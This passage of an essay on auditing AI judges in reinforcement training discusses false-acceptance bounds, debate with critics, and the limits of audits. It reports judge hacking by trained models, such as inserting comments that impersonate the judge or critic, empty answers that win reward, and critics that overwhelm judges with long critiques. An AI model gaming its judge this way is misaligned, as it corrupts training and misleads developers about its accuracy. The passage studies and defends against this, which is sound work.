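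A low ceiling proves that there is a problem, but judges can be inaccurate even when the ceiling is high. If every pair agrees on the wrong answer, d is zero and the ceiling is 100%. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses the same asymmetry to build alarms for AI judges. If two judges disagree, at least one has made a mistake, but judges who agree could still both be wrong.

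Another sign uses the model's own answers and requires knowing what share of them, s, is correct. Experts could estimate this by checking a random sample. Even if judges accept every correct answer, any approval beyond s must go to wrong ones. False approvals therefore make up at least w − s of all answers, and

*f* ≥ (w − s)/(1 − s)

In the hardware shop, customers approved 84% of the new assistant's answers, but only 60% were correct. At least 24 of every 100 answers were therefore false approvals, and the actual number was 30. Customers approved 55% of the old assistant's answers, which was less than the share that were correct, so the same comparison would have detected no false approvals, even though there were 10 per 100 answers.

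The first row of the earlier table from *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* gives a real case with an AI judge. On the test questions, the judge's approval rate rose from 57% to 91% while the share of correct answers, s, fell from 33% to 25%. The minimum false acceptance rate therefore rose from 36% to 88%. The developer could have proved the judge's decline without checking which approved answers were wrong. If s is an estimate, the developer should use the upper end of its range.

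### An AI judge measured throughout training

The most complete measurement of a judge over the course of training comes from a debate-training study that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics and kept the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fixed throughout. The judge graded each solution eight times, and the share of favourable verdicts was the reward. The researchers had the correct answers but used them for training only in a separate comparison run.

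Without a critic, the reward rose while the judge's Matthews correlation fell, and the model's accuracy peaked and then declined. The correlation fell steadily, so it seems to have been an early sign of the decline in accuracy, visible before the peak.

In the debate runs, a second copy of the model criticized each solution and received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The correlation stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

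| Reward | Peak accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Avoiding the later fall in accuracy matters more than gaining the two extra points. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays at its peak accuracy is safer than one that requires stopping at the right moment.

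Part of the delay may come from slower learning. For debate, Kenton and colleagues reduced the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the model to solve problems. Comparing the judge's correlation at equal levels of reward, instead of equal numbers of steps, would help separate the critic's effect from that of slower learning.

Some warning signs were visible without an answer key. The model trained without a critic began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Reading a few dozen transcripts at each checkpoint would have revealed both changes. The time human judges spend is a less reliable sign, because the programmers in Wen and colleagues' study spent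 slightly longer on the programs that misled them more often.

The judge's reward rose almost as much on held-out questions as on training questions, whereas training on correct answers produced a much larger gap between the two sets. Kenton and colleagues suggest that an AI judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, tricks a model learns in training should also appear in its answers to audit questions, which makes an audit more likely to catch them.

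The critic could also mislead the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote long critiques and won almost every time, and the accuracy of the model's solutions collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. An audit that counted only false acceptances would miss this failure, because a judge who rejects nearly everything accepts hardly any wrong answers. This is another reason to measure, at every checkpoint, how often the judge accepts right answers.

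Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fifty words. Its correlation then fell faster, but letting the solver reply to the critic slowed the decline. With that reply, the weaker judge's correlation started lower than the stronger judge's had with a critic, but it fell at a similar rate, and the model's accuracy was nearly as high. The speed of the decline may therefore matter more than the starting level, which is a reason to audit frequently rather than do one thorough audit at the start.

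### Judges who check and judges who repeat

In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the AI judges' mistakes were mostly false acceptances. These made up at least 70% of errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and format, even though most of the solutions were correct.

Elasky and colleagues reported false acceptances as a share of all solutions, so the drop of 7 to 10 points mentioned earlier understates how much critics helped. The table gives false acceptances as a share of wrong solutions, calculated from the published counts. It also shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had done some checking themselves, such as tracing the code or building a counterexample.

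| AI judge | Wrong solutions accepted, consultancy → debate | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61% → 33% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49% → 22% | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 70% → 47% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 42% → 42% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38% → 43% | 67% → 53% |

The three judges that benefited from a critic treated its objections as claims to check. The other two often summarized the critique as if it were testimony. For gpt-oss-20B, the acceptance rate stayed the same while independent checking fell by more than half, so an audit of verdicts alone would have missed the change. A judge like this is probably easier to exploit, because a model only has to make the critic agree.

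Another AI model classified the judges' reasoning, and no person checked its classifications. The fall from 82% to 31% is too large to be explained by sampling error, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

The same measurement would be useful with people. An experimenter can record whether judges open the source, run a test or ask a question, and can ask which check decided their verdict. If judges increasingly name a point the AI supplied, they may be relying more on its argument even if their acceptance rates haven't changed.

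Elasky and colleagues advise developers to label a small sample from the intended task before relying on debate. They recommend using the sample to measure whether the critic recognizes wrong answers better than the judge does alone, and whether the judge checks what the critic writes. A small sample can reveal only large differences. Even with almost 1,000 problems for each of the two unassisted judges, the researchers could rule out only benefits larger than about 3 to 5 points on their main measure.

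### What an audit can miss

Questions with known answers may be easier than the ones developers rely on human judgment for. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, models learned to exploit the AI judge only on hard questions, where an empty answer was often the only one in its group to earn a reward. *OSReward* (2026) reports a similar difference for AI judges that saw only the last few screenshots of a computer task. False acceptances made up 88% of their errors, and the false acceptance rate rose from 20% to 37% for tasks of more than 16 steps. An audit should therefore report results separately by difficulty and length. If false acceptance is higher on the hardest audit questions, it is probably higher still on questions too hard to include.

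Planted mistakes are also a poor substitute for mistakes that training has made convincing. When Kenton and colleagues told a model to give wrong answers, its early attempts contained unexplained leaps and careless omissions, and it sometimes revealed its instructions. The wrong answers in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* were usually fluent solutions with a mistaken set-up or one arithmetic slip. Judges who catch planted mistakes may still miss mistakes like these. Planted mistakes help the audit reach a large enough sample, but it should report the model's own mistakes separately.

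The audit loses value if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the model passes, because this can select for a model that passes by chance or by fooling the judges in a new way. A second set of questions that nobody uses until the end provides a check.

Developers may also want to train on some questions with known answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy collapsed late in training while the reward from the AI evaluator kept rising. Including known answers for 1% of the questions prevented the collapse. The known-answer questions used for training have to be separate from the audit questions.

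Nearly all the evidence on what happens during training comes from AI judges, but people are persuaded by different arguments and respond differently to debate. It is practical to run an AI judge at every checkpoint, and a sudden rise in its false acceptance rate is a good reason to do a human audit sooner. A flat rate is not a reason to postpone the audit, though, because an argument that doesn't persuade the AI judge may still persuade people.
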